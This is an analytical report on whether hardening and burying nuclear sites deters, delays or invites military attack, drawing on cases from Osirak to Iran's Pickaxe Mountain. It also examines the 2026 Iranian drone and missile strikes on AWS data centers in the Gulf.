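The James Martin Center, an American nonproliferation institute, estimated that the halls would be 80 to 100 meters deep, according to an Associated Press story in UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*. Albright's institute puts them at 100 meters or more, and Ben-Yishai cites a Wall Street Journal report of 100 to 135 meters. A single GBU-57 bomb reportedly reaches about 60 meters, which would leave it 20 to 75 meters short.

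All these figures are uncertain because nobody outside Iran is known to have seen the halls. Analysts used the heaps of rock outside to estimate the depth, but CSIS points out that the heaps show how much Iran dug, not in which direction. The entrances are about 6 meters wide and 8 meters high, and a 300-meter tunnel of that size would produce up to 14,400 cubic meters of rock whether it was level or sloped downward. With a 10 percent slope, it would end 30 meters deeper than a level tunnel.

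Exact depth may matter less than the layout. At Fordow the Americans could aim at the ventilation shafts, which they had studied for years. Israel Hayom (2026) attributes much of what the West knew about Fordow's interior to plans that Mossad took from Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. No plans of Pickaxe Mountain are public, and nobody has publicly identified a comparable weak point there. Iran has also bent the tunnel entrances into a U shape, which may stop missiles from flying straight in and weakens the blast from explosions outside.

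### Israel's claim about the centrifuges

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence had concluded Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in the fall of 2025 (Norman, Peled and Ward 2026, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*). CSIS could "neither refute nor substantiate" this from satellite images. It saw no increase in security and only construction vehicles, which suggested that the site could not yet enrich uranium.

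The two findings are compatible, because Iran could store centrifuges in a hall that is not ready to run them. Ben-Yishai writes that Iran cleared the tunnels at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan and then moved machines that had survived the bombing, but this is doubtful for Fordow. Albright and colleagues found that its entrances were still full of soil in November 2025 and that probably nobody had gone in. Any centrifuges that reached Pickaxe Mountain by then more likely came from Natanz, Isfahan or the uncounted machines that Iran had built and never installed.

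Trump did not endorse the claim when reporters asked him about it on July 21. *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They may have, we don't have it on record." He added that centrifuges meant little without uranium: "We follow the material."

That is a reasonable test if the uranium is at Isfahan, about 120 kilometers away, because Iran would have to move it along roads that satellites and drones can watch. The test is less reassuring if some of the uranium is already in the older tunnels next to Pickaxe Mountain.

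### Threats without a strike

Trump said in July that the United States was "going to take out Pickaxe Mountain," then on July 21 that it would hit the area "probably pretty soon." In October he told an interviewer, "We may have to go there" (The News International 2026, *US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, says Trump*). In early November he said that attacking it was "not a big deal" and could take an hour (Croucher 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). On November 26 he said the United States would "absolutely" hit the site if it attacked Iran again, but that "we haven't seen any real activity there" (The Jerusalem Post, *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*).

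A shortage of bombs explains why Trump held back in July better than fear of starting a war does, since the United States and Iran were already exchanging heavy strikes. CSIS reported that the United States was still trying to replace the GBU-57s it had used. It would also have had to drop any more without knowing where the halls were.

The United States could instead collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan, but Iran could dig them out again. A task force of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America would still count collapsing them as success if the site became "inoperable and inaccessible," or if intelligence agencies could watch it closely enough. By the second standard, the United States may not need to bomb the site while it appears inactive.

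Diplomacy probably mattered more by the fall, when the fighting had slowed. On October 31 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Washington preferred diplomacy and that Trump had neither set a deadline for the talks nor decided whether to resume strikes (i24NEWS's *Trump says Iran talks progressing, singles out Pickaxe Mountain as potential target* (2026)). On November 26 Trump said he was giving Iran "every chance to make a deal." An attack on Pickaxe Mountain could have ended the talks.

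A nuclear weapon could reach the halls. Croucher cites the National Research Council's 2005 study, which found that a 300-kiloton earth-penetrating weapon could severely damage granite tunnels about 150 meters down. But no such weapon can penetrate deep enough to contain its fallout. Trump told Newsmax in October, "I wouldn't use nuclear."

The US military has been looking for other ways to reach the halls. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reported that a Pentagon agency had hurried to test munitions that might go deeper than the GBU-57. Trevithick's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (2026) linked construction at an underground test site in New Mexico to the difficulty of attacking Pickaxe Mountain.

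### How doubt protects a buried site

Croucher argues that uncertainty about what a strike would achieve protects Pickaxe Mountain more than its granite does. An attacker could not easily verify that a strike had worked, and something might always have survived. Every strike would also restart the argument in Washington over what it had achieved, which lasted for months after Fordow.

An example shows when this protects a site and when it does the opposite. Suppose each raid has a 50% chance of disabling a plant for four years, and each year of delay is again worth 10 units to the attacker, so the first raid has an expected gain of 20 units before costs. The table shows whether a second raid is worthwhile if each raid costs 15 units or 8 units.

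| What the attacker knows after the first raid | Expected gain from a second raid | Worth it at a cost of 15? | Worth it at a cost of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant survived | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| The plant is disabled | 0 | No | No |
| Nothing | 10 | No | Yes |

Doubt about whether a strike destroyed a plant protects one that survived if another raid would be risky or difficult, because the attacker will not take that on to bomb what may already be rubble. The attacker comes back when another raid is easy and adds little risk, even though the plant may be finished. This fits the return to Natanz in March 2026, when the United States and Israel were already at war with Iran. A raid during a lull or a ceasefire is riskier, since it may restart the war.

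Doubt before the first raid has a similar effect. An attacker who does not know whether Pickaxe Mountain contains centrifuges has to expect less gain from bombing it. This protects the site only while the attacker thinks it is probably not dangerous yet. Iran also cannot show that the tunnels are harmless while it keeps inspectors out. In September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that satellite images could not establish what was happening there and called for inspectors to check. According to CSIS, Iran has reportedly never answered the IAEA's requests for access.

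### Mostly a delay so far

Caine reportedly gave depth as the reason for not attacking the halls at Isfahan, which is fairly direct evidence that depth deterred an attack on them. The entrances were still attacked.

The evidence for Pickaxe Mountain points more toward delay. American officials have not publicly cited its depth as a reason for not bombing it, and Trump says it would be easy to hit. But the reported work on new munitions and the test site is what we would expect if the government were trying to bomb through the rock. A deal could still make that work unnecessary, or Trump could decide to collapse the entrances without waiting for better bombs. The lack of anything worth bombing inside explains the restraint before 2026 at least as well as depth does.

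There is less evidence that burying a site provoked an attack. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute told DW that the damage to other sites had made Pickaxe Mountain more important, and Trump names it more often than any other target. Yet Iran finished much of the hardening in full view, during two periods of war, and nobody rushed to bomb the site before the work was done. If digging had prompted an earlier attack, it would probably have come in February or July 2026.

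*Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes another site where Iran has started digging, near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Construction became visible in December 2025, and by November 24, 2026, the site had at least four active tunnel entrances. Albright's institute says a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out." Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, thinks the site could be a missile base because it resembles other Iranian missile bases, but that it is too early to tell.

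## What the cases show together: deterred, delayed or invited

The table below compares the main cases, counting from the year a rival government learned of each site, as far as the record shows. That can be well before the public learned of it. Washington, for example, knew about Fordow three years before announcing the discovery in 2009, as Fuhrmann notes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*.

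| Site | Protection | Time from discovery to bombing | Attacker and means | Delay achieved | What the owner did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak | Air defenses only | About 6 years | Israel, aircraft | Disputed, from none to 15 years | Enriched uranium in secret |
| Iraq's secret sites | Disguise and dispersal | Attackers missed most of them | United States, aircraft, 1991 | Little from bombing; inspectors ended the program | Hid equipment from inspectors |
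| Kahuta | Air defenses only | Not bombed in 47 years | None | None | Built nuclear weapons |
| Yongbyon | Air defenses only | Not bombed in 42 years | None | About 8 years, from a negotiated freeze | Tested a weapon in 2006 |
| Al-Kibar | Disguise | About 2 years after analysts found the building | Israel, aircraft | Permanent so far | Buried the ruins |
| Natanz | A few meters of cover | 23 years, with sabotage after about 8 | Saboteurs, then Israeli and American aircraft | Up to about a year from sabotage; no known enrichment there since June 2025 | Raised enrichment to 60 percent after sabotage in 2021 |
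| Fordow | About 80 meters of rock or more | About 19 years | United States, GBU-57 bombs | Plant idle since; 3 to 9 months added to Iran's time to a bomb | Kept inspectors out |
| Isfahan tunnels | Deep rock | About 20 years after digging | United States, cruise missiles at the entrances | About a week at one entrance, longer at others | Rebuilt and shielded an entrance |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Deep rock | No reported air strike in 6 years | None | None | Kept building |

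Deeper burial does not seem to have delayed attacks. Natanz lasted 23 years under a few meters of cover before it was attacked, and Fordow lasted about 19 under a mountain, while the exposed plants at Kahuta and Yongbyon have gone longer than either without an attack. The difference between the Iranian figures mostly reflects when outsiders learned of each site, because the attackers hit both within ten days of each other.

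That also makes Iran the fairest comparison, since the three sites had the same owner and faced the same attackers at the same time. Depth affected who could attack each site and how much they could destroy, but the campaign still included all three.

### Dimona, China and Tarhuna

Israel's reactor at Dimona stood above ground in the Negev desert, and foreign governments had known about it since 1960. Fuhrmann writes that Egypt had plans to destroy it during the crisis of 1967, possibly with Soviet help. Egypt never carried them out because Israel attacked first and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, so Dimona's own protection played little part in its survival.

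Several other plans failed because a potential partner refused to help. In 1977 Israel asked Iran to join it in striking Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack South Africa's enrichment plant, and the United States declined. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona in revenge for Osirak, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help. The targets did not have to be underground for these plans to fail.

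China escaped attack twice with its main nuclear plants largely in the open. In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy seriously considered stopping the Chinese program. His options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. American officials decided against it, partly because they thought the military costs were too high, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during the border fighting of 1969, when China could conceivably have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. China began hollowing out a mountain at Fuling for a plutonium plant in the 1960s, after the threat of attack had arisen, and abandoned it unfinished in the 1980s.

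Libya did something similar with chemical weapons. In 1988 American officials publicly discussed bombing its above-ground plant at Rabta, and Libya later started a new one inside a mountain at Tarhuna, southeast of Tripoli. In April 1996 William Perry, still the US defense secretary, declined to rule out force against Tarhuna. Another Pentagon official told reporters that no conventional American weapon could destroy the plant from the air and mentioned a nuclear one that could. The Pentagon soon denied planning to use it. American officials later judged that Libya had stopped work.

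Tarhuna is hard to classify. Its depth may have made an air strike unattractive, but Libya gave up the project before the United States had to decide whether to attack. Rabta, which was not underground, had faced the same kind of threat, so the threats made during Tarhuna's construction don't show that digging invited them.

### What the statistical studies measure

Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the program had a highly autocratic government, or when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about condemnation appeared to hold states back.

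The factors the study reports do not include depth or concrete. Fuhrmann comes closest in a later survey, writing that an attacker will consider whether a raid can succeed, which depends on its own strength and on how many plants it has to destroy. The study's data could hardly have settled the question anyway, because they end in 2000, 25 years before anyone bombed Fordow.

The results on retaliation and condemnation also fit some of the cases poorly. Fuhrmann quotes George W. Bush's memoir, which says that the US Air Force could have destroyed al-Kibar "no sweat" but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have caused "severe blowback." Because the study also counts strikes that leaders decided against, it would treat a case like his the same as an attack. The results are therefore better evidence of which programs alarm leaders than of which ones they bomb.

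Fuhrmann's survey supports the emphasis on threat. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, also considered or built a bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) finds that when a state pursues nuclear weapons, the risk of war is greatest if that state is rising but still weak in conventional forces and faces a dominant power. Many theories instead expect war when a rising state is about to catch up with a stronger one. Schub's finding fits Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007, and Iran in 2025, after Israel had badly damaged its air defenses. It also helps explain why China and North Korea, with their huge armies, were not attacked.

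*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined how well 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. This is evidence that concealment helps, but the study does not isolate the effect of hardening.

With so few attacks, the conclusions depend heavily on which ones researchers include. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at Iraq's Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant. Fuhrmann writes that the strikes significantly curtailed Iraq's work on electromagnetic separation. Bas and Coe leave them out of their data on preventive attacks, arguing that the plant was inactive, inspectors had sealed it, and the United States was punishing Iraq for obstructing inspections.

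*Attacking the Atom* also finds that the attacks that delayed a program were those made well before a weapon was near, which are the hardest to justify under international law. The 2025 strikes on Iran are a reasonable test because they came very late, when Iran already had uranium enriched to 60 percent. American intelligence agencies estimated that the strikes added three to nine months to Iran's time to a bomb, a short delay that fits this finding.

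### Attacking on a guess

Political scientists have also used formal models to explain why a government would start a war over a weapon that does not exist yet. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2011) gives the basic reason, which is that if a new technology is going to shift the balance of power, a state may fight now to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position.

A numerical example illustrates Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden programs. Suppose a rival's bomb would do a state 50 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 30. If the state can see everything, it will attack any program it finds, so the rival does not start one. If a war would instead do 60 units of harm, the state will accept the bomb. Neither case leads to war. War becomes possible when the program is hard to see. If a war would do 30 units of harm, attacking is worthwhile once the state thinks it at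 least 60 percent likely that the rival is building a bomb. A state that is 70 percent sure will therefore attack, and three times in ten it will be wrong.

Bas and Coe's 2016 model adds time. A program must get through an early stage and a late stage before it has a weapon, and its rival only sometimes learns which stage it has reached. Without news, the rival has to estimate the stage. Suppose the program has a yearly chance ε of moving from early to late and λ of moving from late to a weapon. Let α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε), and let S = α + α² + … + αⁿ after n years without news. The probability that the program has reached the late stage is then εS/(1 + εS).

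Here is what that gives for two made-up programs:

| Years without news | ε = 20%, λ = 20% | ε = 10%, λ = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 67% | 30% |

With the first program, the rival's suspicion that it has reached the late stage rises toward certainty. With the second, suspicion levels off at about a third, because a late-stage program would probably have produced a weapon by now, and in the model everyone would know. The rival attacks when it learns that the program is at the late stage, or when its suspicion is high enough that waiting another year is too dangerous. If it attacks on suspicion, it may hit a program that was still at the early stage, which Bas and Coe call a mistaken war. The rival is willing to attack sooner if a bomb would shift power more or if it expects less harm from war.

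The model has no term for burial, but one could be added by making attacks on deep sites harder, which should lead the rival to wait longer. If the tunnels also hide how far the program has got, the rival gets news less often, which in the model generally makes it less patient and mistaken wars more likely. A state that buries a plant but lets inspectors in makes an attack harder without hiding much of its progress. The model treats an attack as the end of the contest, so it cannot represent a raid that leaves half the centrifuges in doubt, as at Natanz.

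To test the theory, Bas and Coe compared 22 episodes with intelligence estimates of each program. They counted a program as nearing success when the low end of the estimated time to a weapon was four years or less. They report that a program's progress, and estimates of it, explain how most of these episodes went. Some of the coding rests on judgment, such as the assumption that the United States seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003, but they say that dropping this and similar assumptions does not substantively change the results.

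Osirak and al-Kibar, the two clearest peacetime raids in the record, are a problem for the theory. Bas and Coe assume that no potential attacker thought either program was nearing success, because neither reactor was finished. Israel may have been more alarmed than they assume, since Menachem Begin said that Iraq would soon have had several bombs. But fallout probably explains the timing better, because both reactors were about to start and bombing them once they were running could have spread radioactive material.

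Governments can also negotiate when a program is getting close to success. In separate work, Bas and Coe argue that governments can make a deal only when the alternative is a damaging conflict. Deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success. The threat of immediate conflict supports a late deal, but the deal also has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep working. The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea looks like a late deal.

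### How an unarmed program can deter

A nuclear program may discourage attack before it has produced a weapon. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways this could work. A state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked. It can threaten to build one quickly and then use it, as China might fear Japan would do in a long war. Or it can leave others unsure whether it already has one. In 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device, but the forces he commanded still invaded Iraqi-held territory.

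The punishment in all of these threats comes late, so an attacker may hope to win the war or destroy the program before the bomb is ready. The threat may also not be believable, because building a bomb is expensive and invites sanctions. Making the threat can even provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt said in 1961 that he would get nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel did, but Egypt did not build them after Israel did.

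Fuhrmann thinks such threats can still work under certain conditions. Rivals must know that the state can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and the dispute must be serious enough for them to believe it might build a bomb. The state should also show restraint, for example by accepting inspections and avoiding work on explosives, since rivals have little reason to hold back if it will build the bomb regardless. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark are more skeptical. They found that this capability provides few security benefits by itself, and Fuhrmann also expects the benefits to be small and inconsistent.

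Syria's secrecy about al-Kibar ruled out this sort of deterrence. Iran met the first two conditions but had become less restrained by 2025. Under Fuhrmann's theory, such a program may invite attack. Iran's program was attacked, though the country's military weakness explains the timing at least as well.

A nuclear program's most durable protection may be its engineers' knowledge. Fuhrmann estimates that a country with enough expertise can rebuild its nuclear sites within a few years. Some equipment can also be hidden, as when the Iraqi centrifuge scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried components under a rose bush in his garden.

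### Dispersal can create more choke points

Dispersal helps most when the sites can replace each other. Misztal and Ruhe of JINSA argued in June 2025 that most of Iran's sites could not. Iran had several uranium mines but only one known mill, at Ardakan, to turn ore into concentrate. The concentrate went to Isfahan to be converted into gas, then to Natanz and Fordow for enrichment, and much of the product went back to Isfahan for storage or conversion into metal. Only the enrichment step had a backup. They thought Israel had therefore made Iran's dispersal a weakness by disabling the steps before and after Fordow.

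An attacker with an 80 percent chance of destroying each of five duplicate sites has only about a one in three chance of stopping the program. If the five sites are instead steps in one process, destroying any one of them stops production, so bombing a single site has an 80 percent chance of success and bombing all five almost guarantees it. The attacker can also pick the step that would take longest to rebuild, or the one with the least protection. In Iran's case, the steps around enrichment were in ordinary buildings at the surface.

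Broken links matter less if the owner has a stockpile, as Iran did. Misztal and Ruhe themselves warned that Iran might "sneak out" using undeclared sites. Outsiders know of no enrichment in Iran since June 2025, which is consistent with their argument about broken links. But the attackers also bombed the enrichment plants, so we can't tell how much the broken links contributed to that.

An owner can also remove a choke point by building a second mill or a second conversion plant, but that gives spies more sites to find.

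### Threatened states dig

Governments that expect to be bombed are the ones that bury their nuclear sites, so a simple count of attacks on buried and exposed sites can be badly misleading. The hypothetical figures below illustrate this, with burial halving the chance of attack in both groups of programs.

| | Buried programs | Attacked | Exposed programs | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
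| Not threatened | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| All | 900 | 81 (9%) | 1,100 | 58 (5%) |

The bottom row alone makes burial appear to nearly double the risk. Real data have the same problem. Nobody has bombed any of Brazil's nine operating sensitive fuel plants, but no one has badly wanted to. To learn what protection does, we have to compare sites that faced about the same threat.

That leaves Fordow and the Isfahan tunnels as possible cases of deterrence by depth. In both, the attacker wanted to destroy the site and could reach the airspace above it, so depth best explains why Israel spared Fordow and the United States struck only the entrances at Isfahan. In the table's other cases, fear of war did more than depth to deter attack.

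Even the Iranian comparison is imperfect, because a government may put its most valuable equipment in its deepest halls, and attackers will then try harder to reach them. Iran did this only partly, since it also enriched uranium to 60 percent in an exposed building at Natanz. If attackers did try harder at Fordow, comparing the damage at each site would understate how much the rock protected it.

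It is harder to show that protection delays attack, because Israel and the United States spared even the exposed buildings at Natanz for two decades. The rock at Fordow perhaps delayed an attack for the five years between Washington's discovery of the plant and the first deliveries of the GBU-57, and for nine days in June 2025, when Israel could not destroy the plant itself. Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain may add to this delay, depending on whether better bombs arrive before a deal is reached.

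The record offers little evidence that burial itself invited an attack. Attackers have rushed to hit unfinished reactors in the open, but not unfinished tunnels. The threats against Tarhuna came closest, but Libya's exposed plant had been threatened too. Fuhrmann and Kreps's results suggest a simpler explanation for why buried sites draw attention, which is that hostile, autocratic states with violent histories alarm their rivals and also have the most reason to dig.

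Secrecy is a better candidate for what invites attack, as both models suggest, and Iraq in 2003 is the obvious example. Bas and Coe include the American invasion in their list of preventive attacks, although Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons program. Its record of deceiving inspectors made its denials hard to believe.

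## The 2026 attacks on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones began hitting data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

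All three sites were exposed. Amazon protects its data centers with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which can keep out intruders but not missiles (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*).

### One zone lost, then two

Amazon divides its cloud into regions and each region into at least three "availability zones." The zones in a region are far enough apart that a single accident should not disable more than one, but all are within 100 kilometers of each other. The UAE region had three zones.

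The first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on March 1. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit a data center and caused "sparks and fire," as quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The fire department then cut the power, including the backup generators, which shut down the zone. Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept working normally because Amazon had designed it to survive the loss of one zone.

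The second UAE zone failed at about 10 a.m. the next day, according to Amazon's updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). The trouble in Bahrain began at almost the same time, according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). These records do not fit the many accounts that date all three strikes to the early hours of March 1.

With two zones down, S3 often failed to store or return data. Customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the UAE region, although existing machines in the third zone kept running. Amazon's database service and the console that customers use to manage their systems also failed. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

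Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages disrupted banking and payments. They also affected ride-hailing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Chan noted that the disruption was local, whereas software faults at Amazon have caused outages around the world.

Bahrain lost only one zone at first, and some services there soon recovered by shifting traffic to the other zones. Another Bahrain zone began to fail on March 23, according to Alkira, a networking company that uses Amazon's cloud. By April 1, the database company MongoDB could not run its customers' systems in Bahrain, move them elsewhere or restore them from backups there, according to its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

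Amazon's design works well against accidents because they rarely strike two zones at once. If each of three zones independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being out at any moment, the chance that at least two are out together is about three in a million. An attacker with an 80 percent chance of disabling each zone would have about a 90 percent chance of disabling at least two. If the service could run on a single zone, the attacker would have to disable all three, and the chance of that would be about 51 percent.

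Copies of data in other countries gave much better protection. MongoDB expected customers with copies in unaffected regions to notice little or nothing, but it had no way to recover data that existed only in Bahrain.

### From one day to more than six months

On March 2 Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day, but it soon warned that recovery would be "prolonged." On April 30 it said customers faced several more months of disruption and that billing remained suspended, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

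On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone that the drones had hit. Its Bahrain region was still offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon was also still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones, according to the outage tracker StatusGator. One of those zones had kept running in March, and Amazon did not explain what had happened to it since. The company said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date.

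The length of the outage is a poor measure of the damage done by the first drones, because Amazon was trying to make repairs in a war zone and Iran attacked its sites in Bahrain again.

### Later strikes

| Date in 2026 | Target | Evidence of damage |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Three Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Amazon confirmed it |
| Probably April 1 | Amazon in Bahrain | Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack |
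| April 2 | Oracle data center in the UAE | Iran claimed it and the UAE denied it |
| July 21–24 | Amazon sites at Zallaq and Askar in Bahrain | Satellite images |

The April 1 date is an inference. Republic Bharat's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*, which relays Financial Times reporting, gives the day of the attack only as Wednesday, and MongoDB reported that its Bahrain systems stopped on Wednesday, April 1. The Oracle strike is disputed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) reports the UAE's denial, while an article for the Modern War Institute presents the damage as fact.

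The July attacks are better documented. On July 21 Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The claim was still unconfirmed the next day, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Bloomberg later found damage at both sites in images from a European satellite, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecom operator, runs the shared Askar site and hosts Amazon's equipment there, ICT Business reported. A conflict database entry, METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Fri 24th July 2026* (2026), records another attack on Zallaq on July 24, after which Iran claimed to have destroyed "the remnants" of the data center.

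### What Iran said it was doing

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which carried out the strikes, said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. It also told state media that it wanted to find out what part the sites played in enemy military and intelligence work, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI.

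Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the US military uses Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it hit were doing any military work. Cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between sites. The United States has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

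RUSI still judged that Iran had very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, since its drones were accurate enough to target them and an Iranian news agency afterward published a list of American technology companies as "legitimate targets." It suggested that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American companies and disrupt daily life. Iran could do all of this without knowing what was on the servers, so uncertainty about their contents gave the data centers little protection when American ownership was reason enough to attack them.

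The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether the attacks were lawful. A data center that serves only civilians is protected, but one that also does military work can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker who does not know what a site is doing can hardly make that comparison.

Around the start of April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards then threatened other companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Intel, Apple, Google, Meta and Oracle, and warned employees to leave their workplaces. The Modern War Institute article gives the total as eighteen companies.

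On April 7 the Guards released a video threatening to act against Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners, if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The video included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight," according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

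### Retaliation, not prevention

Iran was already at war when it attacked the data centers, and the reasons it gave concerned that war, not an AI capability that the United States or the UAE might gain later, so the attacks were not preventive. They also came years too late to stop the computing power from coming into use, since Amazon had opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022. The sites ran ordinary cloud services for banks, shops and governments, and there is no public sign that anyone was training advanced AI models there.

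The July attack fits this reading too. Iran called it retaliation for an American strike on its unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the missiles could have destroyed little computing power that anyone was using. They may have made the region harder to rebuild, but as retaliation the attack mainly showed that Iran could still hit American property.

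Stargate UAE looked more like the targets of past preventive attacks, because it was exposed and unfinished and would soon give its owners a new capability. Israel bombed Osirak at a similar stage. Iran instead made its threat against the cluster conditional on what the United States did. Such a threat is useful only while the target is standing, so Iran had a reason to spare the cluster that Israel did not have at Osirak.

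### How companies and governments responded

Amazon responded mainly by moving its customers to other regions. From the first days it advised them to restore their systems from backups in the United States, Europe or Asia, and by September it said that most had resumed operations elsewhere. This is the only protective measure known to have been carried out on a large scale. It kept the customers running but left the Gulf with less of the computing industry that the region had spent heavily to attract.

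The UAE is reconsidering its own AI project, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. The original plan was a 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported in September that the government would probably spread later phases over several sites around the country. Officials were also considering putting some buildings underground, and the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains in the north and northeast.

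Reuters' sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase was to go ahead with some added protection against air attack, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost.

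Burial seems to have remained an idea. Despite its headline, *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) described it as under consideration, and il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026) still called it an idea in mid-November.

A few meters of cover would probably protect better against drones than it did against American bunker-busting bombs at Natanz, since the drones carry much smaller warheads. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that burial, jamming and air defenses are expensive and may not reliably stop attacks on the power supply or long campaigns by swarms of cheap drones. A fire and a precautionary power cut were enough to shut down the first UAE zone.

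Some investors may be waiting. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the 5-gigawatt campus, but in September, more than a year after the announcement, it had not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war is a plausible reason, though the lease had gone unsigned for nine months before the war began.

The response in the United States was modest. The FBI increased its contacts with data center operators, and experts told a House subcommittee on April 29 that the government should do more to prevent attacks. But the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new security rules for data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg that a data center could do little to protect itself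 from a bomb dropped by an F-16.

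## How far the nuclear record applies to AI clusters

The Gulf attacks were retaliation. No government is known to have bombed an AI cluster to keep a rival from building a more powerful AI system, but some analysts expect it to happen.

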